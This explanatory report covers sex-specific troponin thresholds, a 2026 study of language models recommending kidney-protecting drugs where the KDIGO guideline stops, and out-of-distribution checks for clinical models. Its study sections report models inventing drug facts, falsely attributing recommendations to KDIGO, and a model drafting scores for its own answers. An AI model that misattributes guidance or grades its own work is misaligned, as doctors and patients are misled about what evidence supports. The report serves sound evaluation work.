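Early evidence suggested that shared thresholds missed many heart attacks in women. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 patients with suspected heart attacks at one British centre. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* reports that with a high-sensitivity test and separate thresholds, the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack rose from 11% to 22%, and the share of men from 19% to 21%.

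The same research group then ran a much larger trial, High-STEACS, at ten Scottish hospitals. *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* describes its stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually makes the change but a random draw decides when:

1. Throughout the trial, laboratories ran both an older troponin test and the new high-sensitivity one on patients' blood samples.
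2. For at least the first six months, doctors saw only the older test's result. It had one threshold for both sexes, which was 40 or 50 ng/L depending on the hospital.
3. Five hospitals then switched to the new test, with thresholds of 16 for women and 34 for men. The other five switched six months later.

Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) analysed the results by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The last three rows of the table compare patients treated before and after the switch, and include only those with heart muscle injury as defined by the new test and thresholds.

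| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 22,562 | 25,720 |
| Had heart muscle injury by the older test | 3,521 (16%) | 5,068 (20%) |
| Had heart muscle injury by the new test and thresholds | 4,991 (22%) | 5,369 (21%) |
| Had an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 18% before, 26% after | 38% before, 46% after |
| Had a stent or bypass | 10% before, 15% after | 26% before, 34% after |
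| Had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year | 18% before, 17% after | 18% before, 15% after |

The switch identified 1,470 more women and 301 more men, but it did not clearly improve outcomes for either sex. After adjustment for other differences, the hazard ratio for women was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33), so the true effect could range from an 8% lower risk to a 33% higher one. For men it was 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01).

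High-STEACS changed the test and the threshold at the same time, and together these changes identified 1,470 more women. Of these women, 569 had a troponin above 26, so the new test would have identified them even with a shared threshold. The other 901 had a troponin between 16 and 26. The separate threshold therefore accounts for about 61% of the newly identified women, or roughly 1 in 25 of all the women tested.

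Many of the newly identified women had not had a heart attack. A panel of doctors reviewed the records and agreed on a diagnosis for 1,270 of the women. About 32% had a type 1 heart attack, in which a clot forms on a damaged fatty deposit in a coronary artery. In another 15%, a different problem had left the heart short of oxygen. The remaining 53% had heart muscle injury from some other cause.

They were still at considerable risk. Within a year, 13% of the newly identified women had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 2% of women whose troponin was below 16. That comparison somewhat favors the new threshold, since the second group includes many women with very low levels. Better evidence comes from the 901 women between the two thresholds, whose results would have been considered normal under a shared threshold. Their rate (13.4%) was almost the same as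 that of newly identified women above 26 (13.0%).

### Why finding more women did not improve outcomes

One likely reason is that many of these women did not get treatment. After the switch, 26% of women with heart muscle injury started on two antiplatelet drugs, which help to prevent clots, compared with 43% of men. Women more often had injuries for which these drugs may not be appropriate, but that does not explain the whole gap. Among patients with a confirmed type 1 heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram. Women with troponin levels between 16 and 26 were also less likely to get recommended treatments than women with levels above 26. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, an outside commentator argued that better detection needs to come with a plan to lower these patients' risk or find its cause.

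Treatment may also have helped the women in the trial less. Women with heart muscle injury were 75 years old on average, compared with 68 for men, and were more likely to die of something other than heart disease. A stent or bypass was associated with about half the odds of another heart attack or cardiovascular death in men, but only 10% lower odds in women, and the reduction in women could be due to chance. However, doctors choose whom to treat, so these figures are weak evidence about how well the procedures work. Statins and two other types of heart drug were associated with similar benefits in both sexes.

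Mair is sceptical that separate thresholds add much in emergency departments. He cites several studies in which they reclassified few patients and did not predict risk better. In one, described in *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, separate troponin T limits changed the diagnosis of only two women and one man among 2,734 patients. Mair suggests age and kidney function matter more. Troponin rises with age, and women with a suspected heart attack are on average ten years older than men with one, which may cancel out much of the difference in troponin levels between the sexes.

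The result for troponin T may be out of date. Mills and colleagues point out that the latest version of the test measures the low levels found in healthy women much more accurately, and that its limit for women is half the limit for men. They expect separate limits to have a similar effect for troponin T and troponin I from now on.

A Swedish study also found more diagnoses without clearly better outcomes. *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay* (Kimenai, Lindahl and colleagues, 2020) examined 12,489 patients in a national registry. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* reports that heart attack diagnoses rose by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, and that the hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03). The increase in men suggests that the more sensitive test caused much of the change, because raising the men's limit above the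 shared one can only reduce the number of diagnoses.

To isolate the effect of the threshold, researchers have to change it without changing the test. The Canadian trial CODE-MI does this by introducing a lower threshold for women in hospitals that already use a high-sensitivity test. It started in February 2020 with a target of 24,000 participants and has passed its expected completion date, according to the trial-tracking site Syfrah. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn*, another copy of the trial's registration, lists it as active but no longer recruiting. Its researchers had apparently not published any results by early December 2026. A Danish trial, DANSPOT, is introducing separate thresholds for women and men at 22 centres in random order and examining whether a shared threshold leads to overdiagnosis in men, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study of Population and Sex Specific Troponin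 Cutoffs*.

### What the current guidelines say

The main American and European heart societies and the World Heart Federation published the fifth universal definition in August 2026. The previous version, from 2018, recommended separate limits for women and men on high-sensitivity tests, and the new one makes them part of the definition of heart muscle injury. Mills and colleagues justify this change as a way to avoid systematically under-recognising heart attacks in women. They do not claim that it improves outcomes, and they say its effect on treatment and outcomes still needs research.

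There is a reasonable case for adopting the limits before those results arrive. If a threshold is meant to mark the top 1% of healthy people, 26 is the wrong number for women, whatever doctors do with the result. Separate limits are a group adjustment, like the former race factor in the kidney equation, but researchers can measure the sex difference directly in healthy people, and it appears in most troponin tests. Mair reports that ethnicity has no significant effect on the limits. However, a correct label can still lead to extra tests and hospital stays, which also matter when deciding whether to change the limits.

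The new definition does not require separate limits at every stage of care. The 2023 European and 2025 US guidelines both include rapid pathways for sorting patients soon after they arrive. These pathways often use cut-offs far from the 99th percentile, and the European one- and two-hour versions use the same cut-offs for women and men. In one common approach with the Abbott test, patients below 5 ng/L move towards discharge, while a first result of 64 ng/L or more suggests a heart attack. Both patients described earlier would fall between these values and need a second sample.

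A shared cut-off appears to work well for ruling out a heart attack. *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* cites a study of 4,870 patients in which 99.6% of those with a result below 5 and no worrying ECG changes were not having a heart attack. MIMS's *Uniform threshold to rule out MI works well in male, female patients* (2024) describes a later study that found this cut-off safe and effective in both sexes. The limit of 16 is not a substitute for it, because among patients having a heart attack who arrive within three hours of their first symptoms, as few as 70% have a first sample above the 99th percentile.

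A decision aid therefore has to treat thresholds differently depending on their purpose. It should flag a shared limit of 26 when a doctor uses it to decide whether a woman has heart muscle injury, but not the shared cut-off of 5, which researchers have tested in both sexes.

### Replacing the threshold with a probability

Separate thresholds for women and men don't account for other factors that affect troponin, such as age and kidney function. Among patients with a possible heart attack, about 1 in 3 people over 75 have a raised level, compared with 1 in 20 people under 50. The level is raised in 10% of those with an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) of 90 or more and in 66% of those below 30. Mills and colleagues note that adjusting for kidney function alone would require a different threshold for each stage of kidney disease and each troponin test. Thresholds for every combination of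 age, sex and kidney function would be unmanageable.

A model can use all of these factors at once. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, published in 2023, introduced CoDE-ACS, which scores each patient's probability of a heart attack from 0 to 100. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* lists its inputs as one or more troponin results, age, sex, other illnesses and the hours since symptoms began. CoDE-ACS combines many small decision trees, as does the oximeter model of Sato and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* describes an earlier model, the Myocardial-Ischemic-Injury-Index, which uses only age, sex and repeated troponin results.

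CoDE-ACS was trained on 10,038 patients, 48% of them women, and tested on another 10,286 from seven other groups of patients, where its AUROC was 0.953. It classified 61% of patients as having a low probability of a heart attack when they arrived, and 99.6% of those patients were not having one. Fixed thresholds classified only 27% as low-risk. After repeat testing, about 71% of the patients with a high score were having a heart attack.

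Women made up only 35% of the patients in that test, so the overall results could hide worse performance in women. The developers therefore assessed the model separately in the 3,629 women and 6,657 men. Ideally, such a check covers calibration as well as ranking, because doctors act on the predicted probability.

The developers also tested the model on 1,571 patients in the United States, of whom only 64 (4%) were having a heart attack. The model gave 39 patients a high score, and 24 of them (62%) were having a heart attack, compared with 71% in the original test. Its specificity was still 99%, so the drop probably reflects how rare heart attacks were in this group rather than a failure of the model. Even so, a high score was less reliable for doctors here than the original test suggested.

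### Whether the model still needs a flag

CoDE-ACS takes a patient's sex into account, which avoids applying the same troponin limit to women and men. Its result for a woman could still be wrong if she differs from the people in its training data or if their recorded diagnoses were inaccurate.

Wrong diagnoses are a particular concern for women. In High-STEACS, women had angiograms about half as often as men, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may therefore have missed some type 1 heart attacks in women. A model trained on diagnoses like these will give some women too low a probability of a heart attack. Testing it against similar diagnoses would not reveal the error, because the model's results would match the panel's diagnoses.

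The definition of a heart attack has also changed since 2023. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* describes the CoDE-ACS score as the probability of a type 1 heart attack. The 2026 definition replaces type 1 with a broader category, primary heart attack, which also includes heart attacks caused by a tear in the wall of a coronary artery, a spasm, or a clot that travels from elsewhere. According to the World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack* (2026), some of these causes are more common in women. A model trained to predict only type 1 could give a woman with a torn coronary artery a low score that is correct under the old definition, even though she is having a primary heart attack under the new one.

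Patients in real emergency departments may also differ from those in the studies that produce these models. Mair reports that they are older, more often have kidney or heart disease, and less often have heart attacks (5% to 10% of cases, compared with 10% to 15% in typical studies). A model trained on results from one manufacturer's troponin test also may not work on another's.

So the model still needs a flag for patients it may not fit, but for different reasons that are harder to see. Anyone can compare a result of 20 with limits of 16 and 26, but a score of 30 out of 100 doesn't show a doctor which troponin test the model was built for or how its developers defined a heart attack. MDedge's *Should improve inequities in MI diagnosis* reports that the developers planned a randomised trial comparing care guided by CoDE-ACS with care guided by thresholds. Such a trial could show whether the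 model helps patients overall, but it would not identify every patient the model doesn't fit.

### Tests of language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether language models apply separate troponin limits to women and men. Existing tests measure more general sex bias, mostly in older models. In one early experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 recommended an angiogram or a stress test in 530 of 600 answers about women with acute heart disease and in 595 of 600 answers about men.

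*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers had each model invent 15,000 patients with cardiovascular disease to see how it represented women and men. They also measured how well GPT-4o diagnosed women and men from real patient notes, and concluded that the models reinforce historical bias. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 50 short cases from 44 specialties, written so that the patient's sex gave no clue to the initial diagnosis.

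Tests like these treat different answers for women and men as a sign of bias, which makes sense when sex is irrelevant. With troponin, a model has to give different answers to be correct. A model that calls an Abbott result of 20 normal for both sexes treats them equally but misclassifies the woman's result.

Researchers could test a model directly by describing a patient with chest pain, naming the Abbott test and asking whether the result shows heart muscle injury. They would change only the patient's sex and whether the result is 20 or 30. A model that uses the shared limit would call 20 normal and 30 too high for everyone. One that uses separate limits would call both results too high for a woman and normal for a man. It would also be useful to leave out the name of the test, because the model should then ask which one the laboratory used.

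## Kidney drugs where the guideline stops

When a woman's troponin falls between two published limits, a decision aid can look up which one applies to her. It has no published answer to look up for patients outside a guideline's range, because a panel makes recommendations only as far as it trusts the evidence. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what four language models recommend on either side of the point where a guideline stops. They asked about kidney-protecting drugs for imaginary patients whose eGFR (estimated kidney function) ranged from 59 down to single figures.

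### Three kinds of drug and their limits

The study concerns three kinds of drug:

- RAS inhibitors, such as ramipril and losartan, block a hormone system that raises blood pressure. They also reduce the pressure inside the kidney's filters by more than their effect on blood pressure would explain, according to *Multicentre randomized controlled trial of angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor/angiotensin receptor blocker withdrawal*.
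- SGLT2 inhibitors began as diabetes drugs and make the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. AAFP's *Updates to Management of Adults With Chronic Kidney Disease*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, credits them with lowering the risk of kidney failure and protecting the heart.
- Finerenone blocks the effects of aldosterone, a hormone that can scar the kidneys and heart.

RAS inhibitors and finerenone can both raise potassium in the blood. Failing kidneys remove potassium poorly, and a high level can disturb the heartbeat.

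Kidney specialists around the world use guidelines from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes). The table compares the conditions for starting each drug in KDIGO's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) with the rules Yeh and colleagues used to score the models. ACR is the albumin-to-creatinine ratio in mg/g. It measures how much protein leaks into the urine, and a value of 30 or more is raised.

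| Drug | KDIGO 2024 | Rule in the study |
|---|---|---|
| RAS inhibitor | eGFR of 15 or more and raised ACR | Raised ACR and potassium of 5.5 or less, with no lower limit on eGFR |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | eGFR of 20 or more with type 2 diabetes or an ACR of at least 200; also heart failure at any ACR | eGFR of 20 or more, ACR of at least 200, and either type 2 diabetes or one form of heart failure |
| Finerenone | Type 2 diabetes, eGFR above 25, ACR above 30, normal potassium, and already on a RAS inhibitor | The same, but with an eGFR of 25 or more, an ACR of at least 300 and potassium of 4.8 or less |

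KDIGO also makes a weaker recommendation for SGLT2 inhibitors when eGFR is 20 to 45 and ACR is below 200.

KDIGO advises doctors to continue a RAS inhibitor when a patient's eGFR falls below 30, and to consider reducing or stopping it below 15 if that might relieve the symptoms of kidney failure. But it makes no recommendation for or against starting the drug to protect the kidneys of a patient with an eGFR of 11 who has never taken one.

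Evidence from patients below this limit is limited. *Angiotensin receptor blockers are associated with lower mortality than ACE inhibitors* cites a Taiwanese study of 28,497 people with very advanced kidney disease who were not yet on dialysis. Those who took a RAS inhibitor were slightly less likely to need long-term dialysis (hazard ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). Doctors chose who received the drug, so a difference this small could easily have arisen because the patients who received it were healthier. Yeh and colleagues also mention two small trials in which RAS inhibitors slowed the loss of remaining kidney function in people on peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter.

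Guidelines stop at different eGFR levels. *Management of hypertension and renin-angiotensin-aldosterone system blockade in adults*, from two British specialist societies, recommends ACE inhibitors (one of the two main types of RAS inhibitor) for blood pressure in people with diabetes and an eGFR below 30, including those below 15. *Pharmacological Nephroprotection in Non-Diabetic Chronic Kidney Disease*, from the Polish Society of Nephrology, stops at 15, as KDIGO does. A flag that a patient is not covered therefore has to include the name of the guideline.

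It also has to name the guideline version. KDIGO (2026) upgraded its recommendation for finerenone and similar drugs from weak to strong. KDIGO has since released a draft 2027 update for public review. The announced focus is newer drugs for people without diabetes, so the gap for RAS inhibitors may well remain.

### How the study worked

Yeh and colleagues used 100 vignettes about invented patients with chronic kidney disease. In 75 of them, the patient was missing one or two drugs that the study's rules called for, for a total of 105 missing drugs. The other 25 were decoys, in which the patient already took every suitable drug or had a reason not to take one, such as a past bad reaction. The researchers left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of the test because they had used it to write the vignettes to their specifications.

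The RAS inhibitor was missing in 35 vignettes. In 15 of these, the patient's eGFR was 15 or more, within KDIGO's range. In the other 20, it was below 15, and nine of those patients were on dialysis.

On 3 May 2026 the researchers gave every vignette to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek R1. They ran each vignette three times on each model, for 1,200 answers in all, and set the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation. The main results use the majority answer from the three runs.

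Each model had to act as a kidney pharmacist, follow KDIGO 2024, and either name any missing protective drug or state that none was missing. The prompt included the study's thresholds for SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone. For RAS inhibitors, it gave only the indication, which was chronic kidney disease with an ACR of 30 or more. The study counted a RAS inhibitor as missing below an eGFR of 15 and used a potassium cut-off of 5.5, but the prompt included neither rule.

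Below an eGFR of 15, these instructions conflicted. A model that applied the sentence about ACR literally would recommend a RAS inhibitor, while one that recalled KDIGO's own limit would have no basis for doing so. A model could therefore agree closely with the study's rule by following the prompt literally.

### Agreement inside and outside the guideline

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok detected every missing SGLT2 inhibitor and finerenone prescription. DeepSeek missed one of each. Because the prompt supplied the thresholds, these scores mostly measure whether a model can apply a rule it has just read. The table shows how often each model recommended the missing RAS inhibitor.

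| Model | eGFR of 15 or more | Below 15, not on dialysis | Below 15, on dialysis | All below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15 of 15 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 of 15 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14 of 15 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The models nearly always agreed with the study's rule where KDIGO supports it, but their agreement varied widely where KDIGO gives no guidance. Low agreement there is not an error rate, because Yeh and colleagues invented the rule for patients below 15 as a probe. They state that lower agreement with it is not evidence that a model is less safe. *Boundary-Specific Failure Modes and Safety Trade-offs of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, presented the same percentages as failures. During peer review,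 the researchers reread every answer that withheld the drug, and the published article describes the differences as distinct decision policies.

### Reasons for withholding the drug

The four models withheld the RAS inhibitor 48 times in the 20 cases below 15, and gave an explicit reason every time. In 29 answers the reason was dialysis, on the grounds that a drug meant to delay kidney failure has lost its purpose once the kidneys have failed. Those 29 were all nine of GPT-5.4's answers that withheld the drug, all three of Grok's, eight of Gemini's and nine of DeepSeek's. Yeh and colleagues consider the argument defensible, and note that the two trials cited in their reference answers excluded dialysis patients.

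The remaining 19 answers, ten from Gemini and nine from DeepSeek, concerned patients who were not on dialysis. They cited the danger of high potassium, sudden kidney injury or effects on blood flow. These are also reasonable worries in a patient with an eGFR of 11. KDIGO advises that doctors can often treat high potassium without stopping a RAS inhibitor, but this advice is for patients already taking one, so it does not settle whether to start the drug.

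GPT-5.4's stated reasons are useful because the cases alone cannot show whether it was responding to dialysis or to a very low eGFR. It withheld the drug from nine patients in the whole study. All nine were on dialysis, and they were also the only patients with an eGFR below 10. The other patients in this group were not on dialysis and had an eGFR between 10 and 15.

Potassium had a similar effect only where the prompt didn't specify a limit. All four models recommended finerenone at potassium levels of 4.6 to 4.8, just within the limit in the prompt. When potassium was 5.1 to 5.5 and the missing drug was a RAS inhibitor, Gemini and DeepSeek each recommended it in only one of seven cases. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that many kidney specialists would also lower the potassium before starting the drug.

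### Whether the models flagged the gap

To flag that the guideline does not cover a patient, an AI would have to tell the doctor that KDIGO recommends starting a RAS inhibitor only down to an eGFR of 15 and that the patient is below that. If it warns only that the drug could raise the patient's potassium, it gives a reason for withholding the drug, but the doctor may assume that the guideline advises against it.

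GPT-5.4 came closest. All nine of its answers about dialysis patients said that guidelines do not clearly support starting the drug to slow kidney disease at that stage, and three added that the drug might still be worth considering for blood pressure or heart risk. But it treated dialysis as the guideline's limit, when KDIGO's limit is an eGFR of 15, and it recommended the drug for all 11 patients who were below 15 and not on dialysis.

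Answers like those 11 need a flag most, since they would lead a doctor to start a drug without KDIGO's support. The four models gave 32 such answers. Yeh and colleagues analysed the reasons only in the 48 answers that withheld the drug, and did not report whether any of the 32 mentioned the guideline's limit. How often the models detected that they had gone beyond the guideline is therefore unknown.

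In two dialysis cases, DeepSeek's answers wrongly attributed to KDIGO a recommendation to stop or avoid RAS inhibitors once dialysis begins. A doctor who believed them would think the guideline had settled the question.

The test also gave models little opportunity to flag that the guideline didn't cover a patient. The prompt instructed them to name a missing drug or state that nothing was missing, and the scoring reduced each answer to the drug classes it recommended. A reply that KDIGO does not cover this patient and that a kidney specialist should decide would have scored the same as overlooking the drug. A test of flagging or abstention would have to accept such replies as answers. Three of DeepSeek's answers proposed starting the drug once the patient's potassium was under control, and these also counted as non-detections.

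For a patient with an eGFR of 11 who is not on dialysis, a good answer might read:

> This patient is not on a RAS inhibitor. KDIGO 2024 recommends starting one only down to an eGFR of 15, and I know of no randomised trial designed to test starting one below that level in patients not on dialysis. Starting one might slow the loss of remaining kidney function, but it could raise potassium, which is already 5.2. I suggest asking the kidney team before prescribing it and, if they decide to start one, checking potassium and creatinine within two to four weeks.

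The interval for the blood tests is KDIGO's standard advice for anyone who starts the drug.

### Faulty reasoning and changing answers

Yeh and colleagues also looked for wrong or unsupported claims, regardless of the final recommendation, and found 52. Of these, 33 were factual errors about drugs, such as an invented allergy risk or a reversed account of what sodium bicarbonate does. In the other 19, the model applied a stricter limit on potassium or eGFR than the study did, which may be sensible caution.

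| Model | Cases with a factual error | Cases with either kind of defect | Same drug classes in all three runs | Average overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 9% | 81% | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9% | 10% | 89% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18% | 27% | 60% | 0.74 |

The overlap in the last column is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of drug classes that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. If the answer from one run includes an SGLT2 inhibitor and a RAS inhibitor and the answer from the next includes only the SGLT2 inhibitor, the overlap is 1/2.

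Grok's recommendations matched the study's rule most often and were the most consistent, but Grok made more factual errors than Gemini, which mostly recommended withholding the drug. Matching the rule was therefore a poor guide to the quality of a model's reasoning. In five cases, DeepSeek's three runs gave three different answers. This inconsistency is a practical problem because a doctor normally asks only once.

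GPT-5.4's perfect score calls for some caution because the model also drafted the scores for all four models, including its own. The lead researcher made the final decisions, but may have checked less closely when a draft listed no problems. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* reports a similar ranking from a different set of 50 invented cases, with made-up claims ranging from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 54% for DeepSeek R1. That test asked for a full review of the patient's medicines, and the five models tested, these four and Claude Sonnet 4.6, left out 22% to 48% of the safety-critical points. The near-perfect detection in Yeh and colleagues' study is therefore probably due in large part to its narrow question.

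### What a single accuracy figure hides

The 20 patients below 15 account for 20 of the 105 missing drugs, so a model's overall score is a weighted average:

overall = (85/105) × score within the guideline's range + (20/105) × score below 15

For Gemini this is 0.81 × 98.8% + 0.19 × 10%, or about 82%. Gemini missed one drug in 85 where the guideline applies, and followed a more cautious policy than the study's where it doesn't. A hospital that saw only the 82% figure might conclude that Gemini misses almost one drug in five.

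The overall score also depends on which answers the researchers counted as correct. The first two columns below come from Yeh and colleagues. The third shows what the score would be if withholding the drug had been the right answer in all 20 cases.

| Model | Study's own rule | Without the 20 cases | If withholding were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 100% | 89.5% |
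| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 96.5% | 95.2% |

Grok falls from first place to last and Gemini rises to first, although none of the models' answers have changed. A ranking that one debatable rule can reverse is of little use to a hospital choosing a model.

The opposite problem arises when such patients are rare. If they made up only 2% of the decisions, Grok would get 99.7% and Gemini 97.0% under the study's rule. The models would look almost the same, even though they disagreed about 15 of the 20 patients in this group.

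Yeh and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report results for cases at the edge of a guideline separately, and to report consistency between runs and errors in reasoning. For patients the guideline does not cover, there is no agreed standard to score against, so it would be more informative to report how many times a model recommended the drug, withheld it, or told the user that the guideline does not cover the case.

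### Limits of the evidence

The percentages are imprecise because only 20 cases were below 15. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 64% to 95% for Grok, 34% to 74% for GPT-5.4, and 3% to 30% for both Gemini and DeepSeek. The gap between Grok and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, but the gaps between those two and the others probably are not.

One kidney specialist wrote the rules, oversaw the vignettes, set the reference answers and did most of the scoring. A second specialist, using the same reference answers, scored 20 of the cases and agreed completely with the first on which missing drugs the models had detected. This agreement shows that two people can apply the rules in the same way, but not whether another specialist would have written the same rules.

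The vignettes were also tidier than real records. Each gave a complete, consistent set of results from a single moment, without earlier blood tests to show whether the patient's eGFR was falling quickly or had been stable for years. That history would matter a great deal when deciding whether to start a RAS inhibitor at an eGFR of 11. The researchers used one prompt, and the models are no longer the newest, so current ones may apply different cutoffs. Yeh and colleagues plan to repeat the test on real patients' records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) has already used such records to test medication review in general practice.

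## Statistical warnings that a patient is unlike the training data

A doctor can see which side of KDIGO's published numerical limit for starting a RAS inhibitor a patient is on, but a trained prediction model has no such published limit. It produces a risk estimate for any patient whose data can be entered, as the oximeter-error model did at a hospital where it barely worked. According to *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, unfamiliar patients are one of the main reasons sepsis alarms perform worse at new hospitals.

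Developers can add a check for patients who are unlike the training data. One approach, out-of-distribution detection, compares the patient with that data. Another, conformal prediction, identifies which outcomes are plausible for the patient and gives a single answer only if exactly one is plausible.

### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient is from the average of the training data. It takes into account how much each variable normally varies and how the variables are related:

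D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of the patient's values, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each variable and its relationship to the others. With only two variables, the formula becomes:

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

The z values are the numbers of standard deviations by which the patient differs from the average, and r is the correlation between the two variables.

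Suppose the training patients have an average age of 60 (standard deviation 10) and an average eGFR of 80 (standard deviation 20). Because eGFR tends to fall with age, the correlation is −0.6. Two men of 80 come to the clinic, one with an eGFR of 40 and the other with an eGFR of 120. Both men are two standard deviations from the average on each variable. For the man with an eGFR of 40:

D² = (4 − 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 5, so D ≈ 2.2

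For the man with an eGFR of 120:

D² = (4 + 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 20, so D ≈ 4.5

If both variables follow a bell curve, about 8% of training patients are at least as far from the average as the first man, but only about 1 in 22,000 are as far as the second. A check that flags the most distant 1% (a distance above about 3.0) would flag only the second man, because old age and a very high eGFR rarely occur together. This flag would be useful because, under the 2021 equation, his eGFR implies a creatinine of about 0.3 mg/dL, which suggests that he has very little muscle rather than excellent kidneys.

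The same check would miss a 60-year-old man who has lost a leg and has an eGFR of 85. His eGFR probably overestimates his kidney function, but his distance is only 0.3 because neither variable records the missing leg.

Lu and Ishwaran (2026) point out in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* that no check on a patient's data can detect a change in how those data relate to the outcome. EuroSCORE's drift was a change of this kind, and only the patients' outcomes could have revealed it.

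The opposite error is a false alarm about a patient whose outcome the model predicts well. If height hardly affects the outcome, a very tall man may be far from the training data and still get an accurate prediction. Lu and Ishwaran's method tries to avoid such alarms by measuring distance only on variables that help predict the outcome. They tested it on 61 datasets with artificially altered cases. It performed best when the alterations changed the relationships between variables or pushed values outside the usual range, but older methods were better at detecting distorted values within that range.

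Image models usually need a distance based on features the model has learned instead of on named variables. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from the familiar pictures (AUROC 0.54), because training had not required the model to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The model's confidence is no safer a guide, since a model trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that tumour classifiers can also give a confident answer for a tumour type absent from their training data.

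### Tests on hospital records

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detection methods on two intensive care databases, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the internal features of a neural network that predicted death in hospital.

| Training patients | Patients to detect as unfamiliar | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
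|---|---|---|---|
| One whole database | The other database | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| White | Other ethnic groups | 0.58 | not tested |
| Heart unit | Other intensive care units | not tested | 0.74 |

The check almost always detected patients from another database, but did little better than chance when the unfamiliar patients differed in age or ethnicity. The best of the 24 methods scored only 0.61 for ethnicity. This may be partly because intensive care patients of different ethnic groups can have similar vital signs and blood tests. In that case, the model may work equally well for both groups, or it may fail for one for a reason the data do not show.

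Overlap cannot explain every poor result, because the AUROC was still only 0.74 in eICU and 0.72 in MIMIC-IV when the researchers multiplied a single measurement by ten. Methods that relied on the model's confidence could be much worse. One of them had an AUROC of 0.13 with a simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, which means the network was usually more confident about patients from the other database than about patients from its own.

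A flag for unfamiliar patients is useful only if those patients get worse predictions. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 44,837 patients from three Dutch hospitals. Its models predicted whether a patient who left intensive care would return or die within seven days. The study used an autoencoder to measure how unfamiliar each patient was. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to reconstruct it, with larger errors for patients unlike those it was trained on.

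Every model was less accurate for the 1% of patients with the highest unfamiliarity scores. Among the other 99%, models brought to the Amsterdam university hospital from the other two hospitals performed about equally well whatever the score. An alert at the 99th percentile would therefore find some patients with unreliable predictions, but most of the loss in accuracy from moving a model affected patients who would not trigger the alert.

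Moving a model to another hospital also distorted the predicted risks for heart surgery patients. At the university hospital, 2.2% of these patients returned to intensive care or died. A model trained at a hospital that performs no heart surgery predicted 6.0%, while a model trained at one that treats many such patients predicted 8.5%. The second model ranked the patients by risk better (AUROC 0.76, compared with 0.71) but overestimated their risk by more.

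### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction can be added to any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as a way to put error bounds on predictions without assuming anything about the model, and with few assumptions about the data. It has four steps:

1. Developers set aside some patients with known outcomes, called the calibration set, and do not use them to train the model.
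2. They give each of these patients a strangeness score, which is high if the actual outcome fits the model's prediction badly. A stroke in a patient with a predicted risk of 2% gets a high score.
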